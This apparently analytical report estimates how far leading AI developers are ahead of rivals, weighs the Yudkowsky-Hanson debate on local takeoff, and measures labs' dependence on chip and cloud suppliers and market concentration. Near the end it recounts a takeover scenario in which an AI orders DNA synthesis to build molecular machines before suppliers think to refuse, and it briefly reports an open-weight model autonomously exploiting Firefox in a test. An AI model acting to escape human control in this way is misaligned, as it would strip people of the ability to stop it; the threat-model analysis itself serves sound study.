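Both methods need a scale that works across several years, but the best models can answer nearly everything on any single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) before then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how to "stitch" many benchmarks together. Models that took both an old test and a newer one show how the two compare, so models that never took the same test can share a scale. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained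 to reason at length before answering.

Lee scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (September 2026). At 14 points a year, that 2-point gap is 1.7 months. Anthropic passed Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 67 days after Astra's release, so the lead by the first method was 2.2 months.

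Fable 5.2 scored 174. Epoch AI had by then revised Astra's score to 169, so Anthropic led by 5 points, or 4.3 months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models have the highest scores on the index, so GPT-6.2 Astra must score at least as high as its predecessor's 169. OpenAI was then at most about four months behind, and it may have been level or ahead.

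Another index puts Anthropic slightly ahead. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's Fable 5.2 65 points and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, which was released two and a half months earlier. At that pace, Anthropic's 3-point lead equals about a month and a half of progress.

We can check the second method against the first using cases where OpenAI set a record and Anthropic later matched it. The first three rows use Epoch's scores from September 2026.

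| OpenAI's record | Anthropic's best score then | Gap in points | Forecast time to match | Actual time to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 144.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 months | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 (155.1) | 150.0 | 5.1 | 4.4 months | 4.1 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 155.9 | 5.8 | 5.0 months | 1.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (166) | 164 | 2 | 1.7 months | 2.2 months |

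The forecast was badly wrong only for GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic probably caught up so quickly because it already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which has no score on the public index.

The "actual" times can also depend on tiny score differences. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, 0.03 points short of GPT-5, so Anthropic didn't strictly match GPT-5 until its next big release in February 2026. Ignoring that gap, which is too small to matter, cuts OpenAI's lead from 6.0 months to 3.6.

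### How certain are the scores?

Leads of a few points are hard to measure because the scores are uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is 159 to 165, a range equivalent to about five months of progress.

Scores also change between editions of the index. In one edition, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.00. By September, it had revised the scores to 161.71 and 162.48, which meant Anthropic had taken first place in June.

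In November, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method that can estimate the probability that one model is better than another (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. The 99% figure is surprisingly high, given that Astra and Fable 5.1 were 2 points apart in September. If Fable 5.1's score stayed near 164 while Astra's rose to 169, OpenAI's lead in September was more than four months, not under two.

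The yearly rate of improvement is another source of error. Models without the new kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year, while the best score rose by about 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. A 5-point lead equals 10 months at the slower rate and about 3 months at the faster one.

It's unclear whether progress has sped up again. Extrapolating the trend since September 2024, Epoch AI would have expected a record of about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range, though Epoch cautions that it is only one data point. If the trend has become steeper, dividing by 14 overstates every lead.

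### How often does first place change?

GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that seventeen models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but a developer often replaced its own model. OpenAI set four records in a row between December 2025 and April 2026. Grouping the record-holders in Epoch's September data by company gives a very different picture:

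| Company in first place | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | |

Between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI was in first place on 80% of days, Anthropic on 15% and Google on 5%. The lead changed companies nine times. The 80% figure overstates OpenAI's dominance because Epoch counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader.

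Time in first place is also a poor guide to the size of a lead, because it depends on how fast the whole field is moving. Claude 2, from July 2023, was 6.7 points behind GPT-4, and Anthropic took just under eight months to close that gap. It would have taken under six months at 14 points a year, and 13 months at the 6 points a year typical of the time.

### How far behind are the others?

The lead over the second-best company is usually a few months. Other followers are further back:

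| Follower | Lag behind the best model | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 4 months | Since January 2026 |
| Best open-weight model, on cyber tasks | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Best Chinese model | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Since 2023 |
| Best open model that runs on a consumer graphics card | A year or less | 2025 |

Anyone can download open-weight models, so their lag behind the leading models limits how long any developer can keep an ability to itself, unless the lag grows during the takeoff.

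Epoch AI, which published the four-month figure, also reported that open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, or almost seven months at 14 points a year. One likely reason for the difference is that the average includes the time between open-weight releases, when the best open-weight model falls further behind the frontier.

The two methods do agree when applied to a single model on its release day. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it was released in July 2026. OpenAI had passed that score on 5 March, 4.4 months earlier. Kimi K3 was also 5.2 points behind the best model at the time, which equals 4.4 months of progress at 14 points a year.

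If the actor is a state, the leader is the United States, which has produced every model that topped the index since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its average lead over China is seven months, longer than any American company's usual lead over its closest American rival. A takeoff could therefore be largely concentrated in one country while several companies there stay close together.

A developer can trail the leader and still have a dangerous model. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on cyber tasks but was six to seven months behind the leader. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. It built working attacks on all six without human help, for about $1,000 each, but the researchers couldn't repeat the result with Google's Chrome.

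### What distorts the comparison

**Saturated benchmarks.** Like METR's time horizon, the index has a ceiling, because stitching tests together helps only while there are harder ones to add. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's use of the method, notes that most of the company's benchmarks were below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested measuring the perplexity of its base models, which is how poorly a model predicts ordinary text before the company trains it for particular uses. Perplexity doesn't hit a ceiling in the same way, but companies would have to test their models on the same text, and it would miss whatever they gain from later training.

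Public indexes mostly cover models that outsiders can use. *AI #188* (thezvi) recounts that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before its release because of alignment failures. The index therefore has no record of what OpenAI could do that month. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture from 2008.

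The error from measuring the lead by release dates depends on how long each company holds its models back. Suppose the leader tests every model for four months before release and its rival tests for one. If the leader's releases are two months ahead, its internal models are five months ahead. A developer that stopped releasing its best models would appear to fall behind even if its lead were growing.

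Staggered releases can make one laboratory look ahead when neither is. Suppose two equally good laboratories both improve by 14 points a year. One releases a model in January, May and September, and the other in March, July and November. Each new model is 2.3 points better than the rival's latest, which looks like a two-month lead. Much of the turnover in first place could come from this effect.

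Late November 2026 was an unusually good time to compare developers because, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released flagship models within ten days of one another.

Which developer leads depends on the skill measured. GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall in September, but 3 points behind in software engineering (164 to 167, according to Lee). If software scores also rise by 14 points a year, OpenAI was 1.7 months ahead overall and 2.6 months behind in software engineering, which is probably the most important skill for automating AI research. In November, Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 in robotics and scientific work by agents, but behind in factual knowledge and hard physics problems.

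The runner-up can depend on the index. Fable 5.2 took the record from GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index. On the Artificial Analysis index, it instead passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

**Effort and cost.** Developers let users choose how long a model works on a problem. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi points out that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its highest setting. One setting lower, it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62. OpenAI may well be ahead for a fixed budget. Its cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matches September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. A developer planning to run millions of AI researchers might prefer that lower cost to a slightly higher top score.

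### Calendar months and months of progress

A three-month lead means much more when progress is fast. If AI research runs ten times faster than it does now, three months of work produces what would take 30 months at today's pace.

The larger gap takes time to open. Suppose A is three months ahead of B, and B always follows the same path as A three months later. At 14 points a year, A's lead is 3.5 points. Then A automates its research and starts gaining 140 points a year:

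| Months since A sped up | A's gain | B's gain | A's lead in points | Lead in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 11.7 | 1.2 | 14 | 12 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 2.3 | 24.5 | 21 |
| 3 | 35 | 3.5 | 35 | 30 |

After three months, B reaches the point at which A sped up, and speeds up too. The gap then stays at 35 points, about the distance between Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight model from January 2025. A's lead in calendar time is three months throughout. Anyone who reports a lead during a takeoff should therefore give both the calendar figure and the rate of progress.

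B might not follow A's path. It could close the gap sooner by copying A, or fall further behind if it has fewer chips to run its automated researchers on. Copying through people, such as by hiring A's engineers, probably wouldn't become ten times faster just because A's research did. But B could use its own AI to work out how A's products were made.

When progress slows, the effect on A's lead depends on the cause. If A runs out of easy improvements and returns to its old pace, B keeps gaining quickly for another three months, and the gap shrinks from 35 points back to 3.5. If A hits a hard limit and stops improving, B catches up, and A's lead matters only if A has done something lasting with it by then.

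If progress slows for everyone at once, perhaps because of a shortage of chips, the gap in points stays the same, but B takes longer to reach A's current level. A 5-point lead equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year and ten months at 6.

### Could a seven-day lead be enough?

In Yudkowsky's extremely local scenario, a late spike in ability turns a seven-day lead into a "technological gulf". Yudkowsky imagined that the spike might come when the AI reached superintelligence, or when it understood proteins well enough to build molecular machines.

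The argument depends on how much an AI gains by using its abilities to improve itself. Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium eventually produces. For an AI, *k* is roughly the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. The gains die out if *k* is below 1, and compound much as the world economy does if it is slightly above 1. A seven-day lead requires *k* to be well above 1.

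It also needs each round of improvement to be quick. The first nuclear pile, in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, a pile with the same *k* would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI would improve slowly if it had to wait for new chip factories, and more quickly if it could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers.

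We can calculate how fast the growth has to be. Suppose an AI's ability to do research doubles every *D* days, and a competitor follows the same path *L* days behind. The leader then has 2^(*L*/*D*) times the competitor's ability:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a seven-day lead |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.01 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 1 week | 2 times |
| 1 day | 128 times |
| 12 hours | 16,384 times |

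Steady growth doesn't widen this advantage. If the doubling time stays at a month, a seven-day lead keeps the ratio between the leader and the follower at 1.2. A small lead becomes a large advantage only if the doubling time shrinks to about a day. Hanson expected the economy to double in between a month and a year, which would make a seven-day lead an advantage of between 1% and 17%.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns was human evolution. Reaching *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus* didn't take ten times as long as reaching *Homo erectus* from its ancestors, so better brains did not seem to become much harder to produce. Humans also built up science without being able to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself. The opposing argument is that most problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so returns would shrink quickly.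 Neither argument gives a doubling time. The steady rise of 14 points a year on Epoch's index doesn't show which is right, because an index point doesn't correspond to a fixed multiple of research ability.

One of Yudkowsky's examples has partly come true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and no technological gulf followed. This is only weak evidence against him, since he had in mind an AI that could go on to design molecular machines, which AlphaFold couldn't do.

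Real leads are much longer than seven days, so a developer would need less extreme growth to be 128 times ahead. Its research ability would have to double about every nine days with a two-month lead, or every 17 days with a four-month lead.

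## How much does the leader depend on outsiders?

Compute made up more than half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic rented nearly all of it from other companies. One of them, SpaceX, owns a rival AI laboratory. A developer in this position can have the best model and a large share of the world's compute and still lose much of its lead if its suppliers stop cooperating.

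### Hanson's argument against self-sufficiency

In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), Hanson argued that futurists expect too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. He thought people imagine the future as a set of small, independent units because cells make most of what they need, and small tribes did too until a few centuries ago. Modern wealth comes instead from a worldwide division of labor, in which people in each place specialize in a few things and buy the rest from far away. The gains from specialization easily outweigh the cost of moving the goods.

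One of Hanson's examples was the "local singularity", in which a small group improves a technology so quickly that it can take over everything. The group's progress would have to depend only on advances within that technology, which it could keep making at will, and that progress would have to be enough to dominate the world. He wrote, "The world has not yet seen a technology fitting this description."

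He thought growth in the world economy might well speed up again. The economy had doubled about every 15 years over the previous century, compared with every thousand years before industry. But he expected its parts to speed up together. For example, designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, and the world keeps managing it because it gets richer and can spend more on the problem. In the past, when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

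Hanson granted that self-sufficiency is physically possible. He argued that people would rarely choose it, because groups that trade also become more capable over time and stay ahead of groups that don't. This is a good argument against a project that cuts itself off from the world, but a weaker one against a project that buys from everyone and shares little. A reader made this objection when Hanson reposted the essay on Overcoming Bias during his debate with Yudkowsky. The reader's example was Google, which takes in the rest of the world's advances and keeps some of its own private.

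### Taking ideas in and letting them out

Yudkowsky's reply focused on whether the leader's improvements spread to others. Countries like China catch up with countries like Australia because knowledge crosses borders, while hominids left chimpanzees behind because their genes did not spread to other species. Even if better brains made further improvements come faster, Yudkowsky argues, hominids would not have pulled far ahead if their improvements had kept spreading to other primates. A widening lead therefore requires both a feedback loop and a barrier that keeps improvements from spreading.

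The country comparison is only rough evidence, since growth rates depend on more than knowledge. Yudkowsky chose Australia over Japan partly because he thought Japan's monetary policy had held back its growth.

Whether a barrier exists depends on what the leader gains by selling. Most inventions, like novels, earn their creators more when sold than when kept private. But Yudkowsky argued that a developer would have no reason to sell a discovery that it could quickly reinvest to gain far more than any buyer would pay.

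Hanson was mainly concerned with what a leader takes in, and Yudkowsky with what it lets out. A simple example shows why both matter. Suppose the leader produces 10 units of new ideas a year and the follower 6, with no overlap between them:

| Who shares their ideas | Example | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Change in the gap | Leader's gain from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Hominids and chimpanzees | 10 | 6 | +4 | 0% |
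| Both | Hanson's world economy | 16 | 16 | 0 | 38% |
| Only the leader | Rich countries and China | 10 | 16 | −6 | 0% |
| Only the follower | The reader's Google | 16 | 6 | +10 | 38% |

The leader gets 38% of its progress from outside both when the gap stays constant and when it grows fastest. So knowing how much the leader depends on outside ideas doesn't help us much in judging whether a takeoff is local, unless we also know how much its own ideas leak. AI developers currently leak a lot, or at least others rediscover their methods quickly, since the best downloadable models are only about four months behind the leader.

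### Putting numbers on dependence

Four quantities could measure how much an actor depends on others:

- the share of its costs that it pays to outsiders
- the number of substitutes for each input
- the number of months it could go on improving if outsiders cut it off
- the share of its progress that comes from others' ideas

The share of the leader's costs that goes to outsiders is the easiest measure to calculate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, so operating costs were about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $8.95 billion, or 53%. Anthropic also pays the cloud companies that resell its models. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66% after also subtracting partner fees and marketing,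 which therefore came to about $3.1 billion. If all of that went to outsiders, their share of Anthropic's costs would be about 70%.

A cost share can't show how hard an input is to replace. Anthropic probably pays nothing directly to ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the finest features on advanced chips, but it could not get such chips without them. Counting the substitutes at each step of the supply chain reveals this:

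| Step | Anthropic's main options | Google's main options |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave | Its own |
| Chip design | Amazon, Google, Nvidia, AMD | Its own, and Nvidia |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | TSMC |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML | ASML |

Anthropic uses four families of chips, which protects it if one designer raises its prices or falls behind. But TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, manufactures the main chips in all four. The most useful count is the smallest number of companies whose refusal would stop the chip supply, which is one for both Anthropic and Google.

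How many months an actor could continue depends on what it loses. A laboratory that lost its rented data centers would have to stop most of its work immediately. Losing access to new chips would be much less serious at first because, as Epoch AI points out, companies can still do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. In Tadepalli's simulations, which hold the number of chips fixed, software progress sustained its own acceleration about half the time.

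A leader that can improve for years without new chips might stay ahead for only a few months, because its rivals would keep buying them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic had 1.19 million. If OpenAI had then stopped getting new chips while Anthropic kept quadrupling its compute each year, Anthropic would have passed OpenAI in just over three months. If the world's compute had kept tripling each year, OpenAI's share of it would have fallen from 11% to under 4% within a year.

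Money is another input that outsiders can withdraw. Anthropic's compute commitments are binding, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company's cash before its IPO at $131 billion. That cash would cover more than three years of compute if Anthropic kept spending what it spent in the third quarter, $10 billion. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, which would use up the cash in about 15 months.

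The share of progress that comes from others' ideas is the hardest to measure, since nobody records where each improvement in a model came from. Yudkowsky says Hanson's view, which he notes Hanson hadn't confirmed, is that no single project contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and that human-equivalent AI wouldn't change this. That fraction could grow if AI did most of one laboratory's research. If the leader in the example above produced 100 units of ideas a year instead of 10, while the follower still produced 6, the leader's outside share would fall from 38% to 6%, even if both still shared everything. According to thezvi, Anthropic's main business plan is to "close the loop" by having its AI improve its AI. This would make Anthropic less dependent on other people's research, but it would still need chips from outside suppliers.

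### Renting from a rival

Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main companies renting compute to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google as the main ones renting to Anthropic. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its compute. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, which would make it somewhat less dependent on rented compute but no less dependent on Google.

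Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, resell Claude and offer competing models. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic. A supplier with a stake would lose money by damaging the company, so it is less likely to cut off compute, but it may still favour its own laboratory when chips are scarce.

In May 2026, Anthropic began renting computing capacity from a more direct rival, SpaceX, which had merged with xAI a few months earlier. Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic* reports that Anthropic took all the capacity of Colossus 1 in Memphis, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. In February, Elon Musk had written that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization", but by May he said its senior staff had impressed him.

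SpaceX had technical reasons to rent out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays Bloomberg's report that mismatched chips and communication delays made it hard to connect the site to the company's other data centers. Taking it back would therefore do little for SpaceX's own research. SpaceX could probably find another tenant, though, because AI compute is scarce and rental prices rose in 2026.

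With the extra capacity, Anthropic immediately doubled the usage limits for its coding product and at least quadrupled the limits on how much text API customers could send to its Opus models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. Anthropic would presumably have to reverse some of these increases if it lost the site, since it states in its filing that demand consistently exceeds its compute.

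Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has grown quickly. The original terms implied payments of at least $42.5 billion by May 2029. By late September, the maximum was $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives a later maximum of $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available in December, almost as much as it spent on all its compute each month in the third quarter.

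Anthropic can end the SpaceX contract on three months' notice, so the maximum isn't a firm commitment. By contrast, it has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. The right to end the SpaceX contract protects Anthropic from paying for chips it doesn't need, but doesn't secure its supply. That depends on whether SpaceX can also end the contract, and on how long Anthropic would take to find the same capacity elsewhere.

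### A map of the supply chain

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (November 2026) tried to record these relationships across the whole industry. They started with 36 developers of large models and searched Google for reports of their deals in each month from November 2022. A language model read more than 13,000 documents twice each and extracted every relationship between two organizations. It labelled each relationship by type, such as investment or supply, and by direction where there was a clear supplier and user. After removing rarely mentioned organizations, they had a network of 4,520 organizations and about 37,000 ties.

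In a hand check of 50 extracted relationships, 45 were correct in every respect checked, one had the wrong status, and four couldn't be verified, for reasons such as the page having disappeared. This suggests the extraction is fairly reliable, but it doesn't show how many relationships the search missed.

Google had the most ties, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cen and colleagues also used a method called SpringRank, which orders organizations so that suppliers tend to rank above their customers. TSMC ranked highest, followed by the chip company Groq and several data-center companies, while governments and corporate buyers such as Uber ranked near the bottom. When they counted only the supply of AI models, Anthropic was among the highest. It supplies the companies that build on Claude and depends on the companies that make its chips.

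The largest ten percent of companies accounted for 80% of the ties between companies, and for 86% in compute and hardware, the most concentrated part of the network. Organizations also formed clusters whose members dealt mostly with one another. OpenAI was in a cluster with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic was in one with Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir. The two labs therefore depend in part on different companies, so a failure at one cloud company would probably hurt one lab much more than the other.

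Some of the relationships are circular. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which has committed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. OpenAI's cost share includes its payments to Microsoft but not the investments that help fund them.

The map shows which organizations deal with each other more reliably than which could stop another's work, because it counts a tie the same whether it is a small software partnership or the supply of nearly all a company's chips. In the hardware network, Nvidia had ties to 165 organizations outside its cluster and TSMC had only 27, even though TSMC makes Nvidia's most important chips. The map probably also covers equipment makers poorly, because the search started from model developers and used public documents in English. The equipment maker ASML,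 for example, appears in the published examples mainly as an investor in the French developer Mistral.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising over time, and two of their three measures support this. The third is the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same level of concentration. They report that this number has risen, which means concentration is falling by this measure.

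Researchers could use the dataset to measure dependence directly if they weighted each tie by the share of the customer's supply it provides and the number of months needed to replace it. They could then remove one organization at a time and see which laboratories stop. Removing TSMC should stop nearly all of them eventually, while removing CoreWeave would mostly force its customers to find other data centers quickly.

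### The same share with more or less dependence

Suppose two developers each use 40% of the world's AI compute. A rents 95% of its chips and B rents 5%. If the outside owners stopped renting to them, A would be left with 2% of the world's compute and B with 38%. A's share therefore depends partly on the owners' willingness to keep renting to it.

The difference would also affect who gains from a takeoff. B keeps most of what its AI earns, while the companies A rents from can raise their prices as A's AI becomes more valuable. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, but most of the increase went on compute. A takeoff led by A would spread more of the income to other companies, and those companies and the governments that regulate them would have a way to slow it down. The US already uses this kind of leverage through export controls, and Chinese companies' share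 of the world's AI compute has fallen while the controls have been in force.

Dependence limits a leader only if outsiders are willing to act on it. Landlords would have to give up billions of dollars a month, and if only one withdrew, the others could take over its business. The law may also prevent them from breaking long contracts.

Outsiders would also have to act in time to limit the leader. In Yudkowsky's most extreme scenario, an AI that can improve without new chip factories emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build its own molecular machines. Until it has those machines, the AI depends on outsiders at nearly every step, but they supply it before they have any reason to refuse. In a two-year takeoff, suppliers would have many opportunities to notice what was happening, demand a share of the gains,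 or stop supplying the leader. Dependence should therefore count for more when the takeoff is slow enough for suppliers to react.

### If AI could design and build chips

AI that automates chip design would reduce a leader's dependence on Nvidia and other designers, and might let a lab design chips around its own models. The leader would still need TSMC to make the chips and ASML's machines to print their circuits, so the smallest number of companies that could stop its supply would still be one.

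Automating production would be a much bigger change, and Hanson's essay explains why it would be difficult. He discussed "genie" factories that could make almost any product from a design and a few raw materials. Control over individual atoms wouldn't be enough to build one, because the factory would also have to handle quality control, waste and errors without people. He estimated that manufacturing made up about 15% of GDP, and its machines and buildings about 5%, so making that equipment nearly free would leave most of the cost of manufacturing. He wrote that genie factories would need artificial intelligence far more advanced than anything available at the time.

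A takeoff might produce the technology that Hanson said the world had not yet seen. If AI could run mines, chemical plants and chip factories with little human help, a leader could grow without buying from anyone. It would still need time to build the factories, and until then it would depend on the suppliers it was trying to replace. Those suppliers could respond by charging more, refusing to sell, or automating their own factories.

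Hanson's argument about choice would still apply to a self-sufficient leader, which could probably grow faster by trading because other companies would be using AI too. It would give up those gains only if it expected others to cut it off or wanted to keep its technology from them.

The suppliers may also automate first. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025, and the two companies agreed to explore using AI across ASML's products, research and operations. If ASML and TSMC can buy good enough AI from developers other than the leader, automation could improve chip production without reducing the leader's dependence on them.

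## What do standard indices of market concentration show for AI?

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. For AI developers, it can range from about 300 to more than 3,000, mostly because of differences in how the market is defined rather than errors in the data.

### The formulas

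The HHI is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and six score 1,667. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is four for a market at 2,500. The index also gives the chance that two randomly chosen units, such as two chips, belong to the same firm, which is one in four at 2,500.

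If two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. For example, if a firm with 20% of the market buys a firm with 5%, the index rises by 200 points.

The four-firm concentration ratio (CR4) is simpler. It is the combined share of the four largest firms:

CR4 = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄

The four-firm concentration ratio, the combined market share of the four largest firms, stays the same if the largest firm takes half of its nearest rival's customers, as long as the same four firms remain the four largest.

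The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, compares every actor with every other. The general formula, which *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) sets out in a study of a decentralised AI network, simplifies when the amounts are shares that add up to 1:

Gini = (sum of |*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ| over all pairs, counting each pair twice) / 2*n*

It is 0 when all *n* actors are equal and close to 1 when one of very many actors has everything.

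Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that the HHI mostly reflects the market leaders, whereas the Gini coefficient reflects the whole distribution, so the two can disagree. The AI model section of the supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues has a Gini coefficient of 0.87, which is very unequal, but an HHI of only 360, the same as if about 28 equal companies shared the field. Most of the section's 1,204 companies have very few ties, and these companies raise the Gini coefficient without affecting the HHI much.

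### The five laboratories

Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five American developers used in December 2025 give very different concentration indices depending on whether the developers' shares are measured against their combined compute or against the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents running worldwide.

| Developer | Share of the five | Squared | Share of the world | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
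| OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Total, before rounding | 100% | 2,219 | 38.3% | 325 |

An index of about 2,220 is what a market of 4.5 equal firms would have. The 325 leaves out the users of the other 62% of the world's compute. If none of them uses more than OpenAI, they add at most about 650 points, and almost nothing if they are all tiny. That puts the world index between 325 and about 970, less than half the index for the five alone.

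The narrow market is better if only those five could lead a takeoff. The wide one is better if anyone with enough chips could, or if owners could quickly move chips from advertising or image generation to frontier research. Neither is obviously right, and a project that isn't on Epoch's list, such as a Chinese one, would count only in the wide market.

The five have a CR4 of 90%, which sounds like an extreme oligopoly, but a Gini coefficient of only 0.19, because they are fairly similar in size.

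Errors in the estimates change the index little. If DeepMind used 2.5 million H100e, the top of its 90% interval, it would be far ahead of OpenAI and the index for the five would rise to about 2,450. If it used 1 million, the bottom of the interval, OpenAI's share would rise to 31%, but the index would still be about 2,220 because DeepMind's share would fall.

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Google owns 25% of the world's AI compute, and the other four American hyperscalers together own 46%. Even if those four have equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is at least 1,150.

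### Published estimates

Akimitsu calculates the HHI for each stage of the AI supply chain. The HHI for the use of frontier models is 1,149, based on the OpenRouter snapshot from July 2026, which is equivalent to about nine equal developers. This is a lower bound because the calculation leaves out the square of the small developers' combined share. The omission matters little unless that share is large. If it were 10%, it would add 100 points if one company held all of it, and less otherwise.

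Akimitsu gives a concentration index of about 490 for frontier model developers in 2025, based on how many such models each released. This is equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. But the sample includes 164 models from that year, far more than most people would place at the very front, and the calculation weights them all equally. A developer that put all its compute into one excellent model would have a share of 0.6%.

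The third figure, 1,410, is for cloud infrastructure, where three companies earn 63% of the revenue. Akimitsu uses revenue as a substitute for computing capacity, which nobody reports. The revenue comes from all cloud computing, including ordinary websites and databases.

Concentration is far higher further up the supply chain:

| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by use on OpenRouter | 19% | 1,149 |
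| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
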